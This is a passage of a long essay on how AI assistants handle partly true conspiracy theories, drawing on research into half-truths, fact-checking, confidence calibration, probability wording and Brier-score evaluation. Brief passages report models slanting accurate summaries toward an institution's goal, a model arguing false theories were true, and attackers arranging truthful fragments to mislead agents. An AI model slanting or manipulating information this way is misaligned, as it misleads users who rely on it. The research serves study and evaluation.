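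People also draw conclusions that nobody has stated. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,020 participants, who read statements that might be true or false and then rated new statements whose truth depended on the first ones. One early statement was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. A later one, which is true but contradicts the first, was that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Just seeing the earlier statements changed how people rated the later ones. These statements were quiz items rather than an assistant's answer, and people presumably give more weight to an answer they have asked for. An assistant is therefore partly responsible for what its answer implies as well as for what it says.

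A model can slant accurate information without being told to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 versions of language models 160 invented scenarios in which someone had to make a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Every model summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The goal did not specify how to achieve it.

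The goal hardly affected which facts the models included, changing the gap between their coverage of favourable and unfavourable facts by about 3 percentage points at most. But the models put favourable facts first more often, by 4 to 17 percentage points depending on the model, and described the facts in more flattering language. For example, a cost of up to $8,900 might become "just $8,900". A developer who checked only whether a summary was accurate and complete would miss most of these changes. The scores don't measure how far the summaries would change a reader's mind.

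An assistant told to reduce belief in conspiracy theories also has a goal, and it might state the bot figures correctly but put them last and call them "just" a measure of page requests. Giannouris and colleagues tested ordinary institutional goals rather than this one, so this is an unconfirmed risk for developers to check for.

### Accurate news about vaccines

Accurate statements can mislead many people even when no chatbot is involved. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts two kinds of Facebook post about COVID-19 vaccines. Fact-checkers flag posts that falsely claim the vaccine contains tracking microchips, but not posts that accurately report that a young, healthy person died after getting vaccinated.

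Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate the influence of 13,206 links about vaccines. In total, unflagged content that encouraged scepticism discouraged vaccination about 46 times as much as the misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged.

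The unflagged content did more harm because many more people saw it, although it was less persuasive per view than flagged misinformation (MIT Sloan, 2024). The total effect is the effect per view multiplied by the number of views. If an unflagged story was half as persuasive as a flagged one, for example, people must have viewed unflagged stories 92 times as often to produce a 46-fold difference.

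The estimate doesn't isolate true stories, because fact-checkers can't examine everything and an unflagged story may still be false. It also relies on a model to extend experimental results to Facebook as a whole. But even if the true ratio were much smaller than 46, removing false posts would leave most of the problem in place.

The story about the death is misleading because "after" suggests "because of". Suppose 10 million people get a vaccine, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in any given year. About 380 of them would die within two weeks of the injection even if the vaccine were harmless. A newspaper could report each of these deaths accurately. Readers would need to know how many deaths to expect by coincidence before they could tell whether the reports were evidence of danger.

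An assistant can leave a false impression by simply confirming an accurate report. If a user asks whether a healthy person died soon after a vaccination, "Yes" may be correct, but the user probably wants to know whether the vaccine is dangerous. The assistant should add whether investigators found a connection and whether such deaths are more common than usual among vaccinated people. It shouldn't say that the death was a coincidence unless it knows that, because vaccines do occasionally cause serious harm.

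### Does granting a true part make the rest more believable?

If a true claim lends credibility to whatever comes with it, an assistant that confirms the bot figures might strengthen belief in the plot. *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (2022) tested a version of this idea. In the first of two experiments, 287 people each read a social media post that joined two statements with "therefore". One post said that going green can be expensive for companies (true) and that sustainability therefore puts the environment ahead of people (false). Other participants read a false statement followed by a true one, two true statements, or two false ones.

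People rated posts that began with a true statement as more truthful and honest than posts that began with a false one. Whether the second statement was true made no significant difference. The researchers then showed everyone a counter-message pointing out the flaws in the post, including the unsupported "therefore". The counter-message lowered all the ratings, but posts that began with a true statement were still rated higher.

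The second experiment, with 425 people and posts about genetically modified crops, had more mixed results. At first, the effect appeared only among people who saw little meaning in empty sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". The researchers had predicted this because they thought more discerning readers check the first statement and then become less careful. After the counter-message, the order of true and false statements also mattered for everyone else.

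Participants in both experiments rated how truthful the whole post was, not whether the false half was true, so someone who gave a half-true post a middling score may have understood it perfectly. The posts also used the true statement as a reason for the false one, whereas a good assistant explains that the true statement doesn't support the false one, as in "Bots make most requests for web pages, but that isn't evidence of a plot." If opening with a true statement makes a speaker seem more trustworthy, as the researchers suggest, it could even make the assistant's correction more convincing, though they didn't test that.

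Research on fact-checking gives another reason for concern. *Fact-Checking* (Walter et al., 2020) combined 30 studies with 20,963 participants. Fact-checks moved political beliefs in the right direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, but they worked less well when they refuted only parts of a claim or included a "truth scale", a graphic that rates a claim somewhere between true and false. Ordway (2020) adds in *Rated false* that simpler wording was more effective.

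A correction that refutes only part of a claim should have a smaller effect if the other part is true, so a smaller effect is not necessarily a reason for an assistant to reject a partly true theory outright. Suppose someone gives the statement "bots make most page requests because the government wants to control us" a credence of 60%. A fact-check that refutes only the motive leaves the claim about bots intact, and the person may reasonably feel that they were half right. A smaller fall in their credence could show that they understood the correction. The studies in the review also differed in their claims and audiences, so partial refutation may not be the only cause of the difference in effect.

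In a "truth sandwich", a writer puts a false claim between two accurate statements. According to FitzGerald and colleagues, a 2024 study by Marina Tulin and others found that this format corrected beliefs less effectively than a traditional debunking, but made people less suspicious of the writer's motives. An assistant that people consult repeatedly may have more reason than a newspaper to accept a slightly weaker correction to keep their trust.

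The most recent evidence gives more support to acknowledging the other side. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 543 people in China the false claim that pregnant women shouldn't get a flu vaccine, followed by a correction. One version of the correction gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe. The other first acknowledged common concerns about its risks, then answered them. People who read the second version agreed slightly more that the vaccine was safe, averaging 5.65 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.34. When the correction was labelled as coming from a chatbot, the averages were 5.56 and 5.09.

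Xu and colleagues covered only one topic and didn't measure what participants believed beforehand. More importantly, their message acknowledged a concern to refute it, which is different from granting that part of a theory is true. The experiment suggests that an assistant can mention a user's reasons without undermining its correction, but it doesn't show what happens when some of those reasons are right.

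None of these studies supports hiding the true part of a theory, though they don't prove that acknowledging it is safe. They suggest that the risk lies mainly in how an answer connects the true part to the rest of the theory, and an assistant can control that connection without denying what is true.

### A link, a rival explanation and a verdict

The misleading answer about the military and Meta needs three additions, which could read:

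"These facts don't show that the government replaced most people online, and that claim is almost certainly false. The bot farm was Russian, the military's accounts numbered in the hundreds, and nothing links either to the bots that make most page requests. Search engines, AI training and fraud explain those bots better."

The first two sentences address the missing connection between the facts. Readers will connect the facts whether or not the assistant does, so the assistant has to say which connections the evidence supports. *The Washington Post*'s 2020 article about Tom Cotton didn't do this, leaving readers to assume that if nobody had engineered the virus, it couldn't have come from a laboratory.

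The third sentence offers a rival explanation. In *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, the counter-message attacked the faulty link but didn't remove the advantage of starting with something true, so attacking the link may not be enough. In the vaccine example, readers can make sense of the report once they know how many deaths to expect by chance. None of these studies tested a rival explanation on its own, so this part of the advice rests more on logic than on experiment.

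The last sentence gives a verdict on the whole theory. Ordway describes an experiment with 2,994 American adults in which the label "Rated false" reduced belief in false headlines more than the label "Disputed". "Rated false" would be the wrong label for a partly true theory as a whole, but the assistant can be just as plain about the plot.

A verdict helps only if it is right. In the third experiment by Costello and colleagues, the model openly argued that false theories were true, and people moved towards that view. An assistant therefore has to base its verdict on all the evidence it has, including what it leaves out of the answer, and then check whether someone who read only the answer would reach the same verdict.

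An answer can also mislead by playing down what a partly true theory gets right. If an assistant says of the dead internet theory that people write most web pages and that nobody has found a plot, it should add that bots do make most requests for web pages, whether or not there is a plot. It should also say that the theory is right about the bots but almost certainly wrong about the government.

The additions make an answer longer, but simpler corrections tend to work better. To make room for the additions in the answer about the dead internet, the assistant should first cut the mention of the CIA's destroyed files, which have no bearing on who runs the bots.

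## Can assistants judge and convey how sure they are?

The model answer about the dead internet theory used "probably" for the claim that people write most web pages and "almost certainly false" for the government plot. These words help a user only if the assistant has judged the evidence well and the user understands the words as intended. Either condition can fail on its own. An assistant might correctly give the plot a 2% chance but call it "unlikely", leaving the user thinking the chance is 25%. It might also clearly convey a 60% chance when the evidence supports 2%.

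### How researchers measure a model's confidence

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in a claim is to ask it for a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentage the same way as any other text. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that models produce such numbers partly by imitating how people in the training data express confidence.

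Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. If it answers nine times out of ten that bots make most requests for web pages, this method puts its confidence at 90%. The method measures how consistent the answers are, not whether they are true. A model trained on news reports containing the false claim that bots first overtook people in June 2026 might repeat it all ten times.

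A third method uses the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can ask it whether a claim is true or false and read off the probability of the token "true". Users don't see these probabilities, and companies often withhold them from outside researchers.

For a partly true theory, a developer needs a separate confidence estimate for each claim. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) splits a model's response into single checkable statements and estimates the confidence for each.

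To check calibration, researchers group claims by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its claims that are true. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of ten claims, of which seven are true, and 60% to each of ten others, of which six are true, the gaps are 20 points and zero. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, is 10 points.

The Brier score measures discrimination as well. For each claim, it squares the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. A model that gives a false claim 2% confidence scores 0.0004 on it, while one that gives it 60% scores 0.36. A model therefore gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns.

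### How well calibrated are recent models?

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a percentage for their confidence in each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of famous books, and facts a model could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always said 25% would score 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

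Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newest. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, so cheaper assistants may express their confidence less reliably. Newer models have since replaced the best ones in this test, but the gap between large and small models is a reason to test each product separately.

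Quiz questions have known answers, but users often ask about claims that experts still dispute. A closer test uses the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which experts label many statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, hid the labels and asked models to supply them. The best model without web access, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three people with no expertise in climate science and the 25% expected from random guessing. Nearly all the models were overconfident, especially about statements that the experts had labelled low or medium.

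When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for up to 384 tokens before answering, its overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. In *ConfidenceBench*, by contrast, GPT-5 had better Brier scores at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can work out where a marble will land by reasoning, but not how many good studies support a statement about rainfall, and trying for longer may only produce more reasons for its first guess. If so, letting an assistant think for longer about the dead internet theory won't make up for missing evidence.

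Forecasting is another way to test models on questions nobody can answer yet. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, and mostly did worse than they would have by relying on base rates. Newer models seem to do better, but *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that, over 104 matches, none of four 2026 models had a better Brier score than the betting market, which is hard for anyone to beat.

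Developers can score a model's confidence about a football match once it ends, but they can't do this for the origin of COVID-19, which may never be settled. They can instead test the model on claims that have since been settled, giving it only the evidence available beforehand. For example, they could give a model Cox Media Group's sales pitch for "Active Listening", withhold the later findings of US regulators, and ask how likely it is that the service used voice recordings.

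Assistants are particularly weak at judging misleading combinations of true facts. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), an attacker arranged truthful fragments to suggest rumours that no single fragment established, and all 14 models tested accepted some of the rumours. So a model that does well on separate quiz questions may still become too confident that there is a plot when it reads about bot farms, military accounts and AI profiles together.

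Open models can be much worse. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) compared confidence in correct and fabricated answers across four model families. In pairs with one answer of each kind, confidence was higher for the correct answer only 28% to 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some of the error in assistants' stated confidence comes from how they express it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a fairly well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal reduced the calibration error. Developers may therefore be able to make a model's stated confidence more accurate without teaching it new facts.

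Results in English may not hold in other languages. On one test in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), the expected calibration error in African languages was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities, whereas the two errors were about equal in English. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) found that all the methods it compared were weak at telling true claims from false ones in languages with little training data. Someone who asks about the dead internet theory in one of these languages may get an answer that is much less reliable than it sounds.

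### Why training on human approval can distort confidence

Developers usually train an assistant partly on people's preferences. Raters compare two responses, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. This can reward unjustified confidence as well as flattery. Suppose one response says "Bots overtook humans for the first time in June 2026" and the other says "Bots make most requests for web pages, and probably did in several earlier years." The first sounds clearer and more newsworthy, so a rater who doesn't check Cloudflare's older data may well prefer it.

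Raters also can't judge calibration from a single response; they need a large set of answers. About one in ten claims made with 90% confidence should be wrong, so a single right or wrong answer doesn't show whether the model's confidence was justified.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of training distorts confidence. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before the later stages of training, which included learning from human preferences, but matched it less closely afterwards. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2024 study with a similar finding. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which the percentages stated by models trained this way were better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still overconfident. The training may therefore distort token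 probabilities more than stated percentages. These studies mostly concern older models, and companies have since changed their methods.

A developer can counteract the problem by adding a scoring rule to the reward, such as the Brier score, that penalizes confident errors more than hesitant ones. This requires questions with known answers, which are scarce for the claims that people argue about most.

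### Does it matter who makes the argument?

A model's confidence in a claim can also depend on who it is attributed to. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 political and social topics. Without a named source, average agreement was generally above 90%. It fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China". The largest drop was in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, whose agreement with statements on international politics fell by about 24%.

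In one example, DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that one would expect a Chinese person to support the government's position. Germani and Spitale call the overall pattern an anti-Chinese bias. Loi thinks this example suggests something narrower, that models score a statement lower when it doesn't fit its supposed author. In Loi's later experiment, an argument about national security scored much lower under the name of an anti-war group, which is consistent with that reading.

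Loi also found that an unexpected source could move ratings in either direction. In conversations from December 2025 and January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for loosening Germany's limit on government borrowing at 0.65 when no source was given. When the prompt named Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal strictness, the model raised the rating to 0.75 because such a change of mind made the argument more credible. In another conversation, when the prompt named Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, as the source of an argument for keeping the limit, the model lowered its rating from 0.65 to 0.60 because the position seemed out of character. Either inference might be reasonable in some circumstances, but the model gave no rule for choosing between them. The differences are small, and each comes from a single conversation.

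An answer's stated source seems to matter less when a model only has to give a verdict. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when a label attributed it to themselves instead of another source. They still corrected every wrong answer in the comparison under either label. A shift this small may show up in a fine-grained score without changing a verdict from "false" to "true".

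An older audit, *In generative AI we trust* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It tested ChatGPT and Bing Chat on 25 statements about subjects such as COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. The statements were attributed to US or Russian officials, to social media users from either country, or to nobody. The source had no significant effect on whether the chatbots wrongly classified a statement as true, false or borderline.

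The borderline statements in that audit resemble partly true theories. One was that by 2014 the US had invested over $5 billion in Ukraine "to establish the dominance of Western values", which attaches a disputed motive to a real spending total. ChatGPT classified 79% of all prompts correctly in English, 70% in Russian and 68% in Ukrainian, while Bing Chat scored between 66% and 70%. Only five of the 25 statements were borderline, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the chatbots handled them. Both chatbots are also long obsolete, and the design of the audit by Kuznetsova and colleagues is now more useful than its scores.

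Developers could adapt that design to the dead internet theory by attributing the same traffic figures to Cloudflare, a newspaper and the Agora Road forum, then comparing the model's confidence. Some difference is reasonable if the model can't check the figures, because Cloudflare has the data and an anonymous forum user may not. The difference should disappear once the model is given Cloudflare's chart.

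### Old training data and new searches

A model can be well calibrated when its developers finish training it and become overconfident later because the world changes. An assistant relying on training data from before June 2026 would not know that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network that month. It might report Imperva's 49.6% for 2023 or 51% for 2024 as the current share of bot traffic. It could also describe Digg's relaunched community as still open.

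An assistant might be very confident in an outdated answer, since the answer was correct when people wrote the articles it learned from. Asking it the same question ten times wouldn't reveal the error, because all ten answers would draw on the same articles.

A model with old data also tends to understate the documented part of the dead internet theory and lean towards debunking the whole theory, because bots and AI-written text have both grown. In early 2022, an assistant could have said that AI wrote almost none of the web, but the same answer today would deny something a user can easily look up.

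An assistant should trust its memory less for facts that change quickly. Imperva's estimate of bots' share of web traffic in 2016 is unlikely to change much, but this month's share might. An assistant should search before it answers questions about current quantities and date the figures it gives. If it can't search, it can say, "The latest figure I have is from 2024, and the share was rising then."

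Search can greatly improve confidence judgments. In the IPCC test, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models lack evidence more than they lack reasoning ability. But the IPCC's reports are online, with the confidence label in brackets after each statement, so the model may often have just looked up the label. Nobody has published such labels for most of the theories people ask about.

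A search on the dead internet theory also returns the mistaken press releases and headlines about bot traffic. Many repeat one another, so an assistant that counts each copy as separate evidence will become overconfident. It would do better to check Cloudflare's original chart.

A confident verdict can also come with poor evidence. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), which tested models on biomedical claims, warns that even when models strongly agree on a verdict, the evidence they generate may be incomplete or may not come from the sources. So an assistant can be right that bots make most page requests but cite an article that doesn't support the claim. A user who follows the link may then doubt a claim that is correct.

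### What people think a model knows

Even a well-calibrated model helps users only if its wording conveys its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared three models' token probabilities with people's estimates of how likely the models' answers were to be correct. Participants made these estimates after seeing the question and the model's answer and explanation. Most couldn't have answered the questions themselves.

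When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they saw one right answer and one wrong one, they were more confident in the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 75% to 78% for the models' own probabilities. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability, but their explanations left most of it out.

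In one experiment, longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Claim-by-claim answers about partly true theories may have the same effect. The answer about the dead internet theory is about 150 words long, and it may persuade partly through its length alone. However, the participants had no links to follow and weren't told to check anything. Extra sentences that name a source or state a limit might help users more than the extra sentences in this experiment did.

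Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". These phrases strongly affected people's confidence in the answers. When the researchers kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's token probability, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing responses, and it didn't make participants' own answers to the questions more accurate. The models are also old, and the questions came from exams and trivia quizzes. Still, the result suggests that an assistant should vary its wording with its confidence instead of always sounding sure.

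Some developers might prefer to display a confidence label next to each response. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that people disagree about what such labels mean. Some of the eight people they interviewed took a percentage as the probability that the response was correct. Others took it as the proportion of the response that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

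This ambiguity is especially harmful for partly true theories. If an assistant labels its answer about the dead internet theory "70% confident", a user could conclude that the theory is 70% true or that there is a 70% chance of a government plot. The assistant should attach the number to a specific claim, as in "I'd put the chance of a government plot at about 2%."

In an experiment with 5,151 US adults, Warren and colleagues found that confidence labels and sources had small effects on how people saw a chatbot. The effects disappeared once participants learned whether the response was correct. Users who ask about a secret plot rarely find that out, so their first impression may last longer. But the experiment covered gardening, mathematics and medicine, and people may read confidence labels differently on a political subject.

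### What do "likely" and "unproven" mean to readers?

Organisations that use probability words professionally define them differently. The ranges for "likely" below come from *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, except the US intelligence range, which comes from *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019).

| Organisation | Meaning of "likely" |
|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | 55–80% |
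| NATO | 60–90% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% |
| IPCC | 66–100% |

Ordinary readers differ more widely. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person tends to use a word fairly consistently, but that different people may mean quite different things by it. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers sometimes reverse the intended order of the terms. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took a "rare" outcome to have a 10% chance on average, which is 100 times the chance meant by a doctor who uses the word for one in a thousand.

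Wintle and colleagues tested ways to reduce the confusion. They showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. When people saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. Putting the official range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the overlap to 66%. A link to a table of definitions raised it only to 39%, and fewer than half of the people given the link clicked on it. If an assistant defines its terms on a help page, most users will probably miss the definitions.

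People had more trouble with "unlikely" than with "likely". Their best estimates for "unlikely" averaged 22% to 29%, depending on whether they saw it in a sentence, and varied more from person to person. They also gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than its official definition does, and "almost certainly" a lower one. So if an assistant thinks the government plot has a 2% chance of being true but calls it "unlikely", a user may put the chance above 20%. "Almost certainly false" is much better, but some readers will still take it as weaker than the assistant intended.

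"Unproven" is harder to interpret because it describes the state of the evidence, not a probability. People could call both the laboratory origin of COVID-19 and the plot alleged by the dead internet theory "unproven", although the first is a serious possibility and the second is almost certainly false. A believer may read the word as "not proven yet", and a sceptic as a polite way of saying "false".

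There is little direct evidence about how people interpret "unproven". *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) comes closest. It found that people became less confident in scientific and religious beliefs after an expert admitted not knowing the answer, with a larger drop for science. If "unproven" works similarly, it could usefully lower a believer's confidence in the plot, but it could also make someone who reasonably gives a laboratory accident a 20% chance lower that estimate too much. An assistant can avoid the problem by saying how likely the claim is and then what evidence is missing.

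### Words, numbers and ranges

Probability words sound natural in conversation, but readers disagree about what they mean. Numbers are less ambiguous, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) found that models could learn to express uncertainty about equally well in either form. The main objection to numbers is that they look more scientific than they are. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit raised this objection when the unit began putting numbers beside its probability words. According to the unit's director, the analysts got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments as a result.

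For an assistant, the objection is partly right. An assistant that writes "2.3%" would imply a calculation that nobody has done. A range such as "0–5%" better reflects a rough judgment, and research that Wintle and colleagues cite suggests that giving both ends is clearer than writing "less than 5%". The range should still have a basis, such as a survey of experts or a method that the developer has tested on similar claims. If the model would give 1% in one conversation and 15% in the next, a precise-looking range would mislead the user about how reliable the model's estimates are.

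Ranges can also hide a disagreement about definitions. Bots make about 35% of all requests on Cloudflare's network and 57.5% of requests for web pages. An assistant that reported "35–57%" would seem unsure about one quantity when it has measurements of two. It should give both figures, labeled, or only the one that answers the question.

Answers about the dead internet theory also mix percentages that measure the world with percentages that measure confidence. A hurried reader could take "57.5%" as the chance that the theory is true. It seems safest to use a probability only for the claim that users are most likely to misjudge, and to call it a chance. The relevant part of an answer could then read:

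"Bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in June 2026. The US government is almost certainly not behind this (I'd put the chance that it is at 0–5%), because the bots that researchers can identify mostly belong to competing companies."

The first sentence gives a date, so a user who reads it next year will know to look for a newer figure. It leaves out "probably" because the uncertainty is about what the figure covers, and the sentence states that. In the second sentence, the number in brackets stops "almost certainly" from meaning 80% to one reader and 99% to another. The reason follows the number because several people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what a confidence score was based on.

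No experiment described here tested an answer with this mixture of dated figures, words and bracketed ranges. The bracket experiment measured only whether people understood the intended meaning. A user may understand that the assistant gives the plot a 0–5% chance and still think it is 60% likely.

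## Measuring whether an answer leaves people better calibrated

People can understand an answer without believing it, so researchers have to measure belief afterwards. The debunking experiments mostly used a single rating of belief in the whole theory, which can fall after a good answer as well as after one that rejects the theory outright.

### What a single rating hides

Suppose a user believes a version of the dead internet theory that makes four claims. Two are true: bots make most requests for web pages, and governments run fake accounts. The other two, which this example assumes are false, are that AI had already written most of the web by 2021 and that a US government plot replaced most people online. The user starts with a credence of 0.6 in each claim.

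The Brier score works for people's credences as well as for models' confidence, and lower is still better. The user's initial credences are 0.4 away from the outcome on each true claim and 0.6 away on each false one, so their Brier score, the average squared gap, is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.36) ÷ 4, or 0.26. The table shows how three answers might change this score.

| What the user has heard | Credence in the true claims | Credence in the false claims | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
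|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Flat debunking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Uncritical agreement | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0 |
| A separate judgment of each claim | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The last two columns split the score into its parts:

Brier score = 0.25 + calibration error − discrimination

The 0.25 is the score for answering 50% to every claim when half of them are true. For each group of claims that share a credence, the calibration error is the squared gap between that credence and the fraction of the group that is true. After the flat debunking, the user gives all four claims a credence of 0.2 and half of them are true, so the error is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Discrimination measures how far the fraction of true claims in each group differs from the overall fraction. It is zero when the user gives every claim the same credence,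 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when one group contains only true claims and the other only false ones.

So the flat debunking left this user with worse beliefs than before, and worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. Researchers who collected only a single rating would see it fall from 60% to 20% and count the debunking as a success.

A single rating of the whole theory might even rank the better answer lower. After judging the claims separately, a user who knows that a theory is no more probable than its least probable part will rate the whole at 10% or less. But many people will do something closer to averaging, and the average of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 is 0.5. The best answer in the table would then have moved the user's single rating by 10 points, and the flat debunking would have moved it by 40.

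Experiments that admit only believers have a bigger gap, because they can't measure how much an answer improves sceptics' estimates. A sceptic who initially gives all four claims a probability of 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.34. A good answer could lower that to 0.01 while barely changing the sceptic's opinion of the theory as a whole.

The wording of the rated statement can also distort the results, because the AI-written summary that participants rate often includes their evidence. Someone who rated "Cloudflare's figures prove that the government has replaced most people online" might lower their rating only because they had learned what the figures measure. *Just the facts* tested this by giving one group a statement without the evidence they had cited. Belief still fell, so such narrow concessions can't explain the whole effect. But ratings of that statement don't measure what people now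 think of the evidence, which is usually the part of a partly true theory that is true.

The Brier score also has weaknesses. Four claims are too few to measure one person's calibration, so researchers have to pool many people and many theories. The score also depends on which claims are on the list, and adding three easy, documented ones can make uncritical agreement score fairly well. Researchers should therefore fix the list before anyone writes the answers, and report the central speculative claim by itself as well as in the average. The score also weighs all claims equally, though a false belief in a government plot probably matters more than an error about page requests.

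### Better discernment or just more doubt?

Psychologists who study misinformation have faced a version of this problem for years and have dealt with it using signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators deciding whether a blip was an aircraft. An operator can catch more aircraft by reading the screen better or by raising the alarm more often, and counting the aircraft caught won't show which happened.

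Suppose someone reads 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and accepts 70 of the true claims and 40 of the false. After a warning about misinformation, they accept only 23 of the false claims. That sounds like progress until we learn that they now accept only 51 of the true ones. The standard measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It comes to about 0.8 both before and after the warning. What changed was the person's threshold for believing anything, which researchers call response bias. If they had gone on accepting 70 of the true claims while accepting only 23 of the false ones, d′ would have risen to about 1.3.

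When people rate claims instead of answering yes or no, researchers can try every threshold for accepting a claim and plot the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, which would be 50% if the ratings were random.

This method has led to a serious argument about misinformation training. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, online games that teach players the tricks people use to spread falsehoods. When the true and false news items were comparable, the games did not help players tell them apart, but led them to call more of both false.

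Supporters of the games replied with far more data. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people generally more sceptical. That is a strong result, but Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all the data came from the research group's own experiments. If those experiments shared a flaw, such as false items that were unrealistically easy to spot, 33 of them wouldn't be much more convincing than one. The result still made Stafford think the training was more likely to work, which seems about right.

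Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, and found that people were already better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true. An assistant that makes its users more suspicious of everything therefore worsens the larger problem, which is doubting what is true.

Language models show the same weakness when researchers try to protect them from misinformation. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that most interventions changed three open models' response bias more than their discrimination. On one Llama model, several interventions moved the threshold substantially while changing the area under the curve by less than 0.005.

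Nearly all this research used items that were meant to be either true or false, so it can't show which answer suits a partly true theory. The method is easy to adapt by treating each claim within a theory as an item, but it needs to be paired with the Brier score. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.2 to every true claim and 0.1 to every false one has perfect discrimination but far too little confidence in the true claims.

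### What to do when nobody knows the truth

A Brier score needs outcomes, and some of the claims people most want to ask about have none. One substitute is a reference probability, a careful estimate by a panel of experts or of forecasters with good track records. If the reference is r and a user's credence is p, the user's expected Brier score is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

provided the reference is right. The second term is the same for everyone, so researchers can compare answers by the squared distance between users' credences and the reference.

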